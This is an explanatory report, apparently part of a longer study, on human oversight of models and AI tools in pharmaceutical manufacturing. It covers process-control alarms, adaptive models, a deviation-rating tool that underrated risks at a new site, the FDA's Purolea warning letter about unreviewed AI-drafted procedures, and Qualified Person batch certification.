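| Widen a limit or install a new model | The line continues under the old rules | The quality unit approves beforehand |

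An alarm also needs a default action in case nobody answers. A firm might set the line to stop after ten minutes, by which time it would have discarded about 4 kg. An immediate stop is not always better, because restarting the line risks a second loss. Pauli, Kleinebudde and Krumme (2020), in *Predictive Model-Based Process Start-Up in Pharmaceutical Continuous Granulation and Drying*, point out that the start-up phase can produce material outside the specification.

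Operators will answer alarms more reliably when there are few of them. If an alarm sounds whenever a reading is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the noise follows a bell curve, 0.6 percent of ordinary readings will trigger it. A probe that reports every second would then cause about 22 false alarms an hour. Requiring several high readings in a row would remove most of these but delay real alarms by a few seconds.

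RCPE also uses a threshold of this kind to recognise readings that the probe's cleaning has corrupted. The software replaces them with the average of a window of 20 readings. This keeps the controller from reacting to corrupted readings, but with a dirty probe, it could receive more and more substitute values. Someone should therefore track how many readings the software replaces each hour.

### Deciding which granules are bad

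Automatic discarding works well only if the limits that trigger it are appropriate. Manufacturers have specifications for finished tablets, but RCPE told the meeting that it was unclear how to set tolerances for wet granules, an intermediate product.

Firms have often set limits a few standard deviations either side of past results. The German equipment supplier Körber criticised this at the same meeting because the number of standard deviations is arbitrary and the method gives wider limits to processes that vary more. For example, a limit of three standard deviations allows granule size to vary by 0.3 mm either way if the standard deviation is 0.1 mm, but by 0.9 mm if it is 0.3 mm.

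Körber instead connects models of all the production steps and works backwards from the final specification. For example, if tablets dissolve too slowly once the granules exceed 2.6 mm, the limit should be somewhat below 2.6 mm, regardless of how well the line usually runs. This is a better basis for a limit, although errors in any of the models will affect the limit.

Körber also warned about how firms express a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts that 87 percent of the drug will dissolve within 30 minutes. With enough data, the firm may know the average for those conditions to within 1 percentage point, while individual batches still vary by 8 points. A limit based on the 1-point figure would pass many batches that later fail. The process expert who approves the limit has to ask for the range in which individual future results will fall.

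### What an expert can check inside a model

Physical models let an engineer check predictions with simple arithmetic and no new experiments. In RCPE's granulation trials, 15 kg of powder and 3.6 kg of water entered the granulator each hour. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes roughly 2.4 megajoules, so removing all of it would take about 8.6 megajoules an hour. If the drying air supplies only 5.4 megajoules an hour, at most 2.25 kg of water can evaporate in that time, so a model that predicts nearly dry granules under those conditions must be wrong.

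Such checks do not find everything, because a physical model can obey every law and still leave out something important. Pauli and colleagues, for instance, describe how preheating a dryer stores heat in its steel housing. A model that left this out would underestimate the heat available to the first granules, even if it worked well an hour later. RCPE's moisture model also contains parameters that the team fitted to experimental data, so someone has to check those against real measurements.

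GSK used mechanistic models mainly before production. Besides the dry granulation model, it showed the meeting a model of a continuous process for making an active ingredient. GSK used this second model to find the conditions that put the most strain on product quality, rank the process settings by importance and improve the yield. The company complained that regulators might apply limits meant for machine learning, such as restrictions on predicting beyond the tested range, to mechanistic models.

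GSK has a point, because conservation of mass also holds outside the tested range, but the fitted parts of the model may not. For example, a friction coefficient that GSK measured on one powder could be wrong at a higher pressure. A firm that wants to predict beyond its data should explain which parts of the model rest on physical law and test the others.

The Swiss company DataHow presented a hybrid model for growing mammalian cells. It combines material balances, which track what enters, leaves and remains in the vessel, with machine learning, which estimates the biological rates used in them, such as how fast the cells consume sugar. An expert can check the balances directly and compare the learned rates with what is known about the cells.

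This matters because the machine-learned part of the model can absorb an error made elsewhere. Suppose staff add one litre of sugar solution but record two. The sugar balance then includes sugar that was never added, and the machine-learned part accounts for the difference by overestimating how much the cells consume. The model may still fit the data well, so the usual performance scores can miss the error. DataHow uses graphs to look for biases caused by incorrect feeding information. A biologist who saw sugar consumption jump after every recorded feed would have reason to check the records.

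A purely learned model gives an engineer less to inspect, though how much less depends on its design. An engineer can read the linear equations in RCPE's granule-size model and confirm that more water leads to larger granules in each region. Checking a large neural network in the same way would require trying many inputs and watching the output. Either way, the engineer learns whether the model behaves sensibly in familiar conditions. But RCPE's model is valid only for the one powder mixture the team trained it on, and a sensible-looking equation could give the wrong size for another mixture.

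### When conditions are unfamiliar

DataHow calculates how far new process conditions lie from those in the training data. A large value of this "validity measure" means the model has little basis for its prediction, but the measure does not estimate the prediction's error.

Checking each input separately can miss an unfamiliar combination of inputs. Suppose a line has always used more water when it runs faster, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. One new run has both water and speed two standard deviations above average. Another has water two standard deviations above average and speed two below. Every value is within its familiar range in both runs, but the second combination is new.

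The Mahalanobis distance, a common measure that accounts for the correlation between the inputs, is about 2.1 for the first run and about 8.9 for the second. For two inputs x and y, measured in standard deviations from their averages, with correlation r, the squared distance is (x² − 2rxy + y²)/(1 − r²). A firm could, for example, set a limit of 3 and have the controller reject any setting beyond it.

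Such a limit is particularly useful for a predictive controller, which searches for the settings with the best predicted result. Where data are sparse, those settings may be the ones for which the model most overestimates how good the result will be.

However, the validity measure covers only the inputs that the line records. ISPE's *Holistic Control Strategies for Continuous Manufacturing* notes that the size, shape and density of powder particles can affect how well a feeder works, and that a poorly performing feeder can alter the drug content. If a supplier delivers finer particles and the line doesn't measure particle size, the validity measure will stay normal. Comparing predicted and measured granule size could reveal the problem, as long as the size probe is still in place.

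The two signals require different responses. If conditions are unfamiliar but the prediction matches the measurement, the operator can return the line to tested settings and ask a process expert whether to extend the model's range. If conditions look familiar but the prediction is wrong, someone should check the raw material and the sensors first. The operator should not have to work out either response during the alarm. A sensible default is to switch off the predictive controller and run at constant settings the firm has already validated, while discarding material until the measurements are good again.

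### Models that keep learning

A 2026 review, *Emerging Technologies in Granulation*, describes digital twins, which are virtual copies of a process that software continuously synchronises with sensor data. A digital twin is not necessarily an adaptive model, because a model is adaptive only if new data change its equations. RCPE's size model constantly receives new measurements, but its equations stay fixed.

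A model with a correction term lies between these two. Suppose the model keeps predicting 2.0 mm and the probe keeps measuring 2.3 mm. The software can add 0.3 mm to each prediction without changing the equations. The predictions then look accurate, and an alarm based on the mismatch stops, although the cause of the difference remains. People should monitor the size of the correction as well as the remaining error, and the firm should set a maximum beyond which the line stops relying on the model.

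A fully adaptive model makes this harder, because the correction is hidden in its parameters. If the probe gradually becomes dirty and reads 0.3 mm too high, the model learns to predict the false value, so its predictions match the probe's readings. The controller then reduces the water to bring the reading back to the target, which makes the real granules too small. An operator watching the screen would see nothing wrong. Laboratory staff could find the fault by sieving a sample of granules, since the sieve does not depend on the probe.

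A person's approval also becomes a weaker guide to the model in use with each update. Suppose the quality unit approves a model and allows it to change a parameter by at most 1 percent after each batch. After 50 increases of 1 percent, the parameter is 64 percent above its approved value (1.01^50 ≈ 1.64), although every change was within the limit. The limit should therefore apply to the total change from the approved version.

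The firm can also run a frozen copy of the approved model on the same data without letting it control the line. If its predictions differ from the updated model's by more than a set amount, the frozen model takes over and a process expert examines the updates. The firm has to record which version was in control at each point in every batch, because an investigator who finds bad tablets months later cannot otherwise reconstruct the decisions.

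These measures make an adaptive controller easier to supervise, but draft Annex 22 still excludes such models from critical applications. For many lines, retraining the model offline from time to time would be simpler. The extra supervision seems worth the trouble only if a firm can show that its process changes too quickly for offline retraining to keep up.

### What regulators expect over a model's lifetime

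Participants at the October 2023 meeting agreed that a single round of testing cannot establish that a complex model is fit for purpose. Firms traditionally validate a process with three batches under ideal conditions, which may not show how a model performs with worn equipment or variable powder. The participants proposed gathering data during routine production while monitoring the model. One proposal was to produce the test data only after the firm had declared the model fit, so that the developers could not have adjusted it to those data.

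This fits the ICH guidelines. Q13 covers continuous manufacturing, and the review *Pharmaceutical Application of Process Understanding and Optimization Techniques* summarises Q10 and Q13 as saying that firms should use monitoring and control methods to keep the process under control and capable.

EFPIA's comments show that the preliminary considerations from EMA's Quality Innovation Group mention a protocol for maintaining the model, with a list of measures to check whenever the model changes. These can include its accuracy and a chart of its prediction errors over time.

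Much of EFPIA's criticism concerns where this information should go. If a firm puts its internal procedures in the marketing application, changing a procedure can require a filing with regulators. EFPIA says this has already slowed the adoption of near-infrared measurement. It wants the application to state a validity domain (the conditions in which the model applies) only for high-risk models. It also notes that one passage of the considerations limits this to high-risk models, while another includes medium-risk ones.

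EFPIA is probably right about detailed procedures, since a firm should be able to improve its monitoring chart without waiting for approval. But if a model steers the line, regulators have good reason to see its validity domain, even if the model is only medium-risk, because that domain determines when the controller may act without a person.

EFPIA also objects to discussing the risks of incorrect use in the application, because it considers human error a matter for the firm's own quality system. That division makes sense for a model that works without an operator. But RCPE's scheme relies on operators to deal with the faults that its controller can't correct. The scheme can therefore fail if an operator dismisses an alarm, and regulators who saw only the model's accuracy would miss that risk.

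EFPIA is also concerned about models that run alongside production without influencing it, which it fears firms will avoid if they have to register them. Light requirements seem justified until someone acts on a model's predictions, because running it this way lets a firm check its recommendations against what operators did before deciding whether to give it control.

The FDA's near-infrared approach rates a change partly by its effect on the model. This takes more work on a line with several connected models, because a firm has to trace the effect through all of them. Suppose engineers replace the lamp in the Raman probe and recalibrate it, and every drug reading rises by 0.1 percentage points. The feedback controller that keeps the drug content on target is unchanged, but it will now lower the granules' actual drug content by 0.1 points to bring the readings back to target.

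Draft Annex 22 may complicate such reviews. It would apply to the learned granule-size model on RCPE's line but not to the physical moisture model, which would stay under Annex 11, even though a mistake in either model can spoil the same tablet.

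## Classifying deviations and drafting quality records with text models

Text models should be among the easiest systems to put under human review. A deviation report can usually wait a few hours, so a quality department has time to read everything a model writes about it, whereas a continuous tablet line wastes granules while it waits for a person's approval. Two recent cases show how review of text models can still fail. At one company, a quality team approved a model's risk ratings one at a time and missed an error that affected a whole site. At another, AI wrote the specifications and procedures for making medicines, and the quality unit did not check them adequately.

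### A deviation tool at a packaging site

When staff report a deviation, someone rates its risk. Firms usually investigate high-risk deviations more thoroughly, so a rating that is too low can mean that nobody finds the cause or checks which other batches the deviation affected.

Bhandari's client used a model it had trained on a sterile site's data to propose initial incident ratings. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the tool based each rating on a description of the incident and the reporter's answers to a few questions, and the quality team then approved it. At the packaging site, the model never proposed a high rating. Bhandari doesn't specify the type of model.

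Suppose an operator finds a roll of labels for 5 mg tablets on a line that is packing 10 mg tablets. If some of those labels reached bottles, patients could take twice their dose. A model trained to rely on words like "sterility" might still rate the deviation low, because the deviation report doesn't contain them. A packaging specialist would probably object. Now suppose the camera that checks the labels was off for four minutes, and staff found no wrong labels afterwards. A suggested rating of "medium" would look reasonable, even if the specialist would have chosen "high" without seeing it.

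The reviewers also had few chances to notice that something was missing. Suppose the site has 12 deviations a month, 8 percent of them deserve a high rating, and four people share the approvals. Each approver handles three reports a month and should see one that deserves a high rating about every four months. A tool that never gives a high rating would be right to withhold it in 92 percent of cases. Even a careful approver could use the tool for months before having good reason to doubt it.

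### Comparing months of ratings

Bhandari and the client found the error in a periodic review, when they compared the ratings by site. The imaginary site produces 36 deviations in three months. If each has an 8 percent chance of deserving a high rating, the probability that none of them does is 0.92 to the 36th power, or about 5 percent. After ten months and 120 deviations, the probability is about one in 22,000.

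The firm needs a sensible estimate of the normal rate to make this comparison. Packaging may really produce fewer high-risk deviations than sterile filling, so the packaging site's own ratings from before the firm introduced the tool are a better guide than the sterile site's. If the normal rate is 3 percent, the probability of seeing no high ratings falls below 5 percent only after 99 deviations, which take more than eight months to accumulate.

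Checking many sites also produces false alarms. If a firm reviews ten sites, each with 36 deviations and a true high-risk rate of 8 percent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one site will have no high-risk deviations by luck. A firm that sees a run of 36 deviations with none rated high-risk therefore has reason to reread the reports. If the run reaches 120, it has reason to stop using the tool at that site until someone can explain the result.

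US rules already require firms to evaluate each product's quality standards at least once a year, including a review of investigations (section 211.180(e), in eCFR). But grouping the deviations by product could hide this error. If the packaging site handles 12 products with 12 deviations each per year, any one product has a 37 percent chance of having no high-risk deviations. Each annual product review would therefore look normal, even though it would be extremely unlikely for the site to have no high-risk deviations among all 144. The firm should also group the ratings by anything that might make reports differ from the training data, such as the site, the type of process or the language in which staff write.

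Trends are less useful when a tool fails only some of the time. If it underrates half of the high-risk deviations, it will give about five high ratings in 120 deviations instead of nearly ten. An accurate tool would give five or fewer by chance about 7.5 percent of the time, so ten months of data would still be inconclusive.

A blind check works faster. A packaging specialist could rate 30 old reports without seeing the tool's ratings. If 8 percent of reports deserve a high rating, there is a 92 percent chance that the sample contains at least one. If the tool underrates half of those, there is a 71 percent chance that the sample contains at least one it underrated. The check might take the specialist a day or two, and could have been done before the packaging site started using the tool.

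After the review, the client tightened its change control so that using the tool at a site it has not been trained on now requires a formal change and an assessment first. This addresses the fault the client found, but a new type of product or a redesigned report form at an existing site could cause the same problem without triggering the rule. Training the model on a site's own data does not guarantee correct ratings either, because if people there used to rate label mix-ups too low, the model will learn to do the same.

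### Purolea's specifications and procedures

In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which made homeopathic medicines in Livonia, Michigan, including one labelled as relief for shingles. The FDA's warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), has a subsection on inappropriate use of AI. The firm told the investigators that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations, and that the agents had produced its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

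The FDA cited section 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a medicine's identity, strength, quality and purity. The rule applies whether the author is an employee, a consultant or a computer program. The FDA concluded that if a firm uses AI to help create such documents, it must review them to make sure they are accurate and comply with GMP.

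Other parts of the regulation require more readers. Section 211.186 requires one person to prepare each master record and another to check it independently. Under section 211.100, the departments concerned must draft, review and approve production procedures before the quality unit approves them. AI makes it easy to satisfy these rules only on paper. If the preparer merely copies the model's text and signs it, nobody may consider whether it is correct until the checker reads it.

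The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its products without first validating the manufacturing process. The firm replied that it was unaware of this legal requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

A reviewer can miss such an omission even after checking every sentence of an AI-written procedure. The mixing time, temperature and sampling plan might all be right, and the firm would still have no evidence that the process works reliably. To notice what is missing, the reviewer needs to know the requirements already or get a list of them from a source other than the model.

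Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), suspects that nobody at Purolea had this knowledge. She thinks the FDA has no objection to drafting documents with AI, and that the problem was that these documents were unreviewed and completely inaccurate.

Richardson also noticed that the FDA focused on the AI tool's outputs and did not address the information that went into it. She recommends a closed system, where the manufacturer knows the source material. This would help reviewers trace a statement back to a regulation or a laboratory result. But knowing the source material helps only if someone compares it with the tool's intended use. Bhandari's client had built its own tool and could find out which site's data the tool was trained on, yet still used it at the wrong site.

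Purolea had many problems besides AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and a loading door that exposed the production area to the outside. The firm released medicines without microbiological tests and accepted suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable. It also did not adequately test the identity of ingredients at high risk of a type of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA considered two of the firm's products unapproved new drugs.

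Purolea had stopped making medicines by the time of the letter. The FDA still asked what the firm would do about unexpired products on the market, and told it to notify the agency before resuming production. The agency also advised the firm to hire a consultant qualified under section 211.34, which requires anyone advising on manufacturing to have enough education, training and experience. Purolea had in effect used an AI agent as its consultant without establishing that the agent was competent.

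The case is poor evidence of how often AI causes quality problems, because the FDA had ample other grounds for a warning letter. Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026) describes a search of FDA warning letters and inspection reports for the words "artificial intelligence". Each of the five documents reviewed mentioned AI alongside more serious and better-established violations. Earlier warning letters about AI concerned whether an AI system was a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

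The lawyer James Boiani told BioSpace that this was a traditional GMP action, but that the problems came from replacing people with software. The FDA's account does not show that Purolea ever had people who knew the rules. AI may simply have allowed a firm without this knowledge to produce documents that appeared to reflect it.

### Which outputs the quality unit must clear

The FDA added that if Purolea resumes production and uses AI to help with GMP activities, such as developing procedures and specifications, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and ..." by an authorised person from the firm's quality unit.

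In *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), DLA Piper interprets the letter broadly. It advises that people must review and approve all AI-generated outputs, and says the FDA considers failing to do so a GMP violation. If this applied to image classifiers, someone from the quality unit would have to approve 300 vials a minute.

The rest of the regulation does not support such a broad reading. Section 211.68(b) allows lighter checks on simple, reliable computer systems. Section 211.122(g) goes further for certain labels, letting firms use electronic equipment to examine every label without requiring anyone to confirm each result. If people inspect hand-applied labels by eye instead, one person has to examine them and another has to verify the examination, so in this case the FDA trusts suitable equipment more than a single human inspector.

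The condition also applies to one firm with a particular history, and the FDA's examples are documents. Morgan Lewis reads the requirement as covering AI-generated compliance documents, procedures and recommendations. This reading fits the letter and the older rules better than DLA Piper's does, although the FDA did not define "AI agent" and "any output" is broad.

The deviation tool is harder to classify legally. A static classifier that only sorts reports into three groups looks like a computer system under section 211.68. But this tool also asked questions and proposed corrective actions, and even a risk rating is arguably a recommendation. The legal classification would have made little practical difference to Bhandari's client, because its quality team was already approving every rating, much as the FDA would require of Purolea, and the error still persisted.

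Michael Davis, then acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later stated the requirement more generally. He called AI a legitimate aid but said that an expert from the quality unit must clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent "before it can be acted upon". *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes him from a report by Inside Health Policy. The FDA made his appointment permanent in September 2026, according to *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

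The letter requires an "authorized" reviewer, while Davis asked for an expert, which comes closer to addressing what went wrong at Purolea. Unlike the letter, he also specified that the reviewer must clear the output before it is used. Applied to every model, this would stop a controller from adjusting the water on a tablet line until someone from the quality unit agreed. Davis probably did not mean this, since he was talking about AI agents and mentioned document creation, and the FDA has accepted since 2008 that not every automated step needs a person watching it. Still, the quotation is second-hand, and a firm should be careful about basing its whole system of oversight on it.

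Manufacturers lacked clear guidance even before the Purolea letter. At a conference in December 2025, experts asked the FDA to clarify how it would regulate AI that firms use to make a product but that is not part of it (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*). Vernessa Pollard of DLA Piper told BioSpace that she expected guidance on AI in GMP within one to two years.

In the meantime, a cautious firm in the US could have its quality unit clear every GMP document that a model drafts and every quality decision that a model recommends. For a classifier that acts alone, the firm could document why section 211.68 applies and how it chose the frequency of checks. In the EU, draft Annex 22 would exclude language models from critical applications even with human review, although EMA's 2026 workshop reopened that question.

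### How thoroughly to check a draft

The National Law Review article suggests that a standard that requires less review for more reliable tools might encourage innovation. Without a clear standard for how much review is enough, quality staff have good reason to keep checking everything, because the FDA could hold them responsible for an error.

Section 211.68(b) already contains a sliding scale of this kind for computer records and data, but section 211.22(c) requires the quality unit to approve all procedures and specifications, however reliable the model that drafts them. The unit could perhaps spend less time on a draft from a well-tested tool, but it would still have to approve the draft before it took effect.

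For long documents, the tool would have to be extremely reliable before the quality unit could safely do this. Suppose a procedure contains 60 statements that could be wrong, such as weights, times and references to other procedures. If a language model gets 98 percent of them right and its errors are independent, about 70 percent of the procedures it drafts will contain at least one error. If a reviewer then finds 90 percent of the errors, about 11 percent of the approved procedures will still contain at least one. With 99.9 percent accuracy, about 6 percent would contain an error before any review.

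These figures are illustrative, so a firm has to measure its own tool's accuracy on its own documents. It should count serious errors separately, because a wrong mixing time matters more than a wrong form number. Master records justify line-by-line review, even where a firm checks only a sample of deviation ratings, because a mistake in a master record can affect every batch made from it, while a mistaken rating affects one investigation.

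Lawyers and consultants disagree about what kind of evidence the FDA expects. DLA Piper cites the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI to support the principle that firms must validate AI tools for their intended use. Drapeau thinks the same guidance proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible enough for a defined use, not validation of the model. The Purolea letter doesn't settle this, because the FDA found that the firm had not validated its manufacturing process, and did not ask it to validate its AI agent. In practice, the firm would need much of the same evidence for validation or a credibility assessment, including a description of the task and test results on realistic examples.

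The National Law Review article also suggests that the FDA could assess AI tools itself under a voluntary programme, which might be more efficient than having every manufacturer assess them. Such a programme could catch generally poor tools, but it would not have replaced a local test at the packaging site.

Drapeau argues that firms should define tasks narrowly. An AI agent that can find and summarise old deviation reports may not be able to determine the root cause of a new deviation. Suppose a tablet press repeatedly produces tablets that are too light. An agent could find five old reports that attribute the problem to worn parts, and then suggest that cause here too. A reviewer can confirm the summary by opening those reports, but someone has to measure the parts to find out whether they are worn now.

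The most useful check therefore depends on what the firm asks the model to do.

| Task | Error that is easy to miss | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a deviation's risk | Ratings that are consistently too low for one site | Compare ratings by site, and have a specialist rate a sample blind |
| Find similar past deviations | A relevant report left out | Search separately by equipment or batch number |
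| Summarise an investigation | A changed time, quantity or batch number | Compare the summary with the original records |
| Propose a root cause | An explanation that fits the reports but not the equipment | Examine the equipment, and see whether the problem returns after the repair |
| Draft a procedure or specification | A missing legal requirement | Use a list of requirements prepared without the model |

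Firms also need to know whether their reviewers find these errors. Dechert (2026), another law firm, recommends audit trails showing that reviewers identify and resolve gaps in AI-generated content. An audit trail can show that someone approved a 40-page procedure in two minutes. It is weaker evidence that a review was good, because a reviewer who corrects 30 commas and misses a wrong temperature leaves a longer trail than one who corrects only the temperature. If managers judge reviewers by the number of changes, reviewers will probably make more trivial corrections.

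Drapeau proposes testing instead whether reviewers can spot specific faults under realistic time pressure, such as an invented reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation, or a changed fact. A firm could insert such errors into drafts and count how many each reviewer finds, as long as it removes them all before the drafts are used. This test also needs a fairly large number of errors. Finding all of 20 inserted errors shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that a reviewer detects at least 86 percent of errors of that kind. The firm should also delete a required step from some drafts, because a reviewer who is good at finding wrong statements may still overlook missing ones.

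## Certifying a batch: the decision reserved for the Qualified Person

A Qualified Person (QP) must certify each batch before a firm can sell it in the European Union, however accurate the firm's models are. The firm can still argue about whether a person has to look at every vial, plate or deviation rating.

EMA reports that regulators at the October 2023 meeting insisted that the Qualified Person must decide whether to certify a batch, "only supported by technology", to fulfil the duties in Article 51 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on human medicines.

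EU rules reserve the signature for the Qualified Person (QP) much more strictly than the work behind it, so it is less clear how much the QP has to know before signing.

### What the certificate covers

Article 51 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) makes the Qualified Person (QP) responsible for ensuring that each batch was made and checked in line with national law and the marketing authorisation, the licence that describes how a firm makes and tests the medicine. A batch from outside the EU must also undergo laboratory analysis in a member state, unless the EU has an arrangement with the exporting country. The QP certifies each batch in a register, which must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

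The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the GMP guide on batch release, contains a model certificate for the QP to sign, stating that all manufacturing stages fully complied with GMP and the marketing authorisation. This statement covers how the firm made and tested the batch and does not guarantee every tablet. The company that holds the marketing authorisation has ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy.

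Annex 16 lets a validated computer system stop uncertified batches from reaching saleable stock, but only a Qualified Person can certify a batch for sale.

The QP's discretion is also limited. The QP can refuse a batch even if it passed every test. If the mixer ran for 18 minutes instead of 15, the QP may still certify the batch, provided that it meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment finds that the effect is negligible. But the QP cannot certify a batch that fails a specification essential for release, according to *The EU Qualified Person*, an article from the training organisation ECA.

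### What the Qualified Person may delegate

Regulators have struggled to define the minimum a QP must do personally. The first Annex 16, introduced in 2002, was supposed to give guidance on this, according to *New Concept paper on Annex 16 of the EU-GMP Guide*. The training firm NSF-DBA reported that the regulators' later concept paper for a revision still listed the question among those that member states interpreted differently.

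The 2015 version requires the QP to ensure only three things personally: that the firm's manufacturing authorisation permits the certification, that the firm has met any additional national requirements, and that the certification is entered in the register. The QP may delegate 21 other tasks to trained staff or third parties. These include making sure that records are complete, that processes remain validated, that test results meet the specification and that investigations have gone far enough to support release. The QP remains responsible for all of these tasks, and should have "on-going assurance" that relying on the firm's quality system is justified.

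A QP could perform all three personal duties, which are mostly administrative, without opening the batch record. But Annex 16 also requires the QP to have detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for, and according to ECA's article, QPs must review batch-specific data before certifying. The most sensible reading is that a colleague may check the record line by line and the QP may rely on a summary, as long as the QP understands the process and has grounds to trust the summary. Since the annex allows delegation to people and organisations, a trained person should still be accountable for the checks when software performs them.

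### Liability, and the new directive

A QP who neglects these duties can lose the right to work as one, at least for a time. Under Article 52 as adopted, member states must enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and they may suspend a QP as soon as proceedings begin. Article 52 sets no fines, damages or criminal penalties. Those depend on national law, so the same mistake may have more serious consequences for a QP in one country than in another.

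The EU has adopted a replacement for the directive, but the old one still applies. Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, according to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026). The law firm expected publication in December and says most of the new rules will apply 24 months after they enter into force, which would be around the end of 2028.

The reform will change the article numbers. The Council of the European Union's compromise text from February 2026 places the QP in Article 151 and batch release in Article 153, but DG SANTE's *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a presentation by the Commission's health department, warned that legal references might change during the linguistic check. The compromise text still refers to batch release by a qualified person, so the reform doesn't appear to let software make the decision.

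A firm will be able to carry out manufacturing steps at decentralised sites under the responsibility of a QP at a central site. The firm must enable that QP to do the job, for example by providing access to the decentralised sites' electronic systems and documents. This change makes QPs more dependent on electronic data, which may be almost the only information a QP at a central site has about a batch.

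### Reviewing only the exceptions

In review by exception, software checks every entry in a batch record against its limits and shows the reviewer only the entries outside their limits. Annex 16 neither mentions this method nor rules it out.

Suppose software flags 12 of the 400 entries in a record. A person would need 67 minutes to read the whole record at ten seconds an entry. They could instead spend five minutes on each flagged entry and finish in an hour, which is probably a better use of their time if the other 388 entries are sound.

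The QP can justifiably trust those 388 entries without reading them, but needs evidence against several kinds of error.

| What could be wrong | Example | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | Someone entered the maximum mixing time as 51 minutes instead of 15 | A comparison of all limits with the approved master record, and tests on both sides of each limit |
| The value | A thermometer reads two degrees too low | Calibration results, and a log of every manual change to the data |
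| A missing entry | The second humidity reading never arrived | A count of expected and received entries, with every gap flagged |
| An event with no field in the record | Powder leaked from a hose | Free-text comments from operators, which a person reads |
| A combination of values | Moisture and tablet hardness are both just within their limits | A process expert's assessment of which entries belong together |

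The first kind of error is fairly easy to exclude if the software uses fixed rules. If every entry has an upper and a lower limit, the firm can test one value just inside and one just outside each limit. That makes 1,600 tests for the whole record, which a computer can run quickly. The firm has to repeat the tests whenever a limit changes, and the QP should be able to see whether any limit has changed since the previous batch.

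A learned model that looks for unusual patterns needs statistical evidence that it works, as an image classifier does, but it could be a useful addition. If the firm lets the model add flags but never remove those raised by the fixed rules, its mistakes will take up the reviewer's time without hiding a departure the rules have caught. Too many extra flags would still make the important ones easier to overlook.

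Before relying on the software, the firm could have people read complete records alongside it. If they read 30 records, each with 388 unflagged entries, they will have checked 11,640 such entries. If they find no departure that the software missed, the firm can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one unflagged entry in 3,900 contains one, assuming that the errors are independent and that the readers find them all. At that rate, the software could still miss a departure in one batch out of ten. The firm therefore also needs the direct tests of the rules, and should keep reading an occasional record in full.

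The number of flags can also point to a software fault. If batches average 12 flags and the flags occur independently, about one batch in 160,000 would have none. A QP who receives a record with no flags should ask whether the software was working before concluding that the batch was perfect.

### When a prediction replaces the final test

Real-time release testing relies on software even more. The firm judges some properties of the finished tablets from measurements and model predictions made during production, instead of testing the tablets in a laboratory. Annex 16 allows this where regulators have authorised it. The QP must then ensure that the batch complies with the authorised programme rather than with the usual finished-product tests.

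Two of the systems at the October 2023 meeting could contribute to such a programme. EMA reports that RCPE presented machine-learned "soft sensors" to predict how tablets will dissolve. Soft sensors are models that estimate something no instrument measures directly. Merck KGaA claimed that its chromatography network supports real-time release testing.

The dissolution model discussed earlier predicts 87 percent after 30 minutes, with errors that have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the specification is at least 80 percent, the software will not flag this prediction. But if the errors follow a bell curve and the model has no bias, there is about a 4 percent chance that the true value is below 80 percent. To reduce this chance to 1 percent, the firm would have to require a prediction of at least 89.3 percent. The QP therefore has to know which limit the software applies to the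 prediction and why the firm chose it.

Review by exception can make this worse, because the dissolution prediction might be one of the 388 entries that the QP never sees. A firm should show the QP any prediction that replaces a release test, whether or not the software flags it. The QP should also see the model's version, whether the batch was within the conditions on which the firm tested the model, and how the model's recent predictions compared with laboratory dissolution results.

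A QP has no discretion over a failed specification, and the same should apply when the prediction falls below its limit, because the authorised programme takes the place of the specification. A QP who suspects a faulty sensor would need an investigation that demonstrates the fault. A few tablets that dissolve well in the laboratory would not be enough, because they may not come from the affected part of the batch.

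Importers may gain less from real-time release testing. On a plain reading of Article 51, a prediction made in a factory outside the EU does not count as an analysis carried out in a member state, so the firm would still have to test the batch after import unless an arrangement with the exporting country applies.

### The case for reserving the decision

One reason to require a person is accountability, since a regulator can discipline a QP, for example by suspension, in a way it cannot discipline a model. Without the QP, the company could still be fined or sued, but nobody with a personal stake would have to make the decision before patients receive the medicine. That stake gives the QP a reason to be careful, though it doesn't provide the information needed to decide correctly.

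The QP can also judge combinations of events that nobody foresaw. A power cut that stops the granulator for ten minutes, a replaced sieve, and humidity near its upper limit might each be negligible alone, but together they could affect how the tablets dissolve. A record with 400 entries contains 79,800 pairs, and no firm will write a rule for each one. An experienced person cannot examine them all either, but may know which ones matter.

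Review by exception weakens this argument unless the firm designs it carefully. Twelve flagged entries form only 66 pairs with each other. They form another 4,656 pairs with unflagged entries, and a QP who sees only the flagged entries cannot consider any of those pairs. The software should therefore show related entries with each flag. If it flags a long mixing time, for example, it should also display the results for how evenly the drug is spread, even if these are within limits.

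Independence from production is another reason to reserve certification for the QP. A production manager under pressure to deliver has an incentive to explain away a problem, while the QP's legal duty gives them a reason to resist that pressure. This independence is imperfect because the firm usually pays the QP. The Council's compromise text offers some protection by requiring the firm to inform the authority immediately if it replaces a QP unexpectedly. The firm can't threaten software's career, but it does choose the software's limits. If production managers can widen those limits without approval from the quality unit, the software is no more independent of production than they are.

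### Can the signature become a formality?

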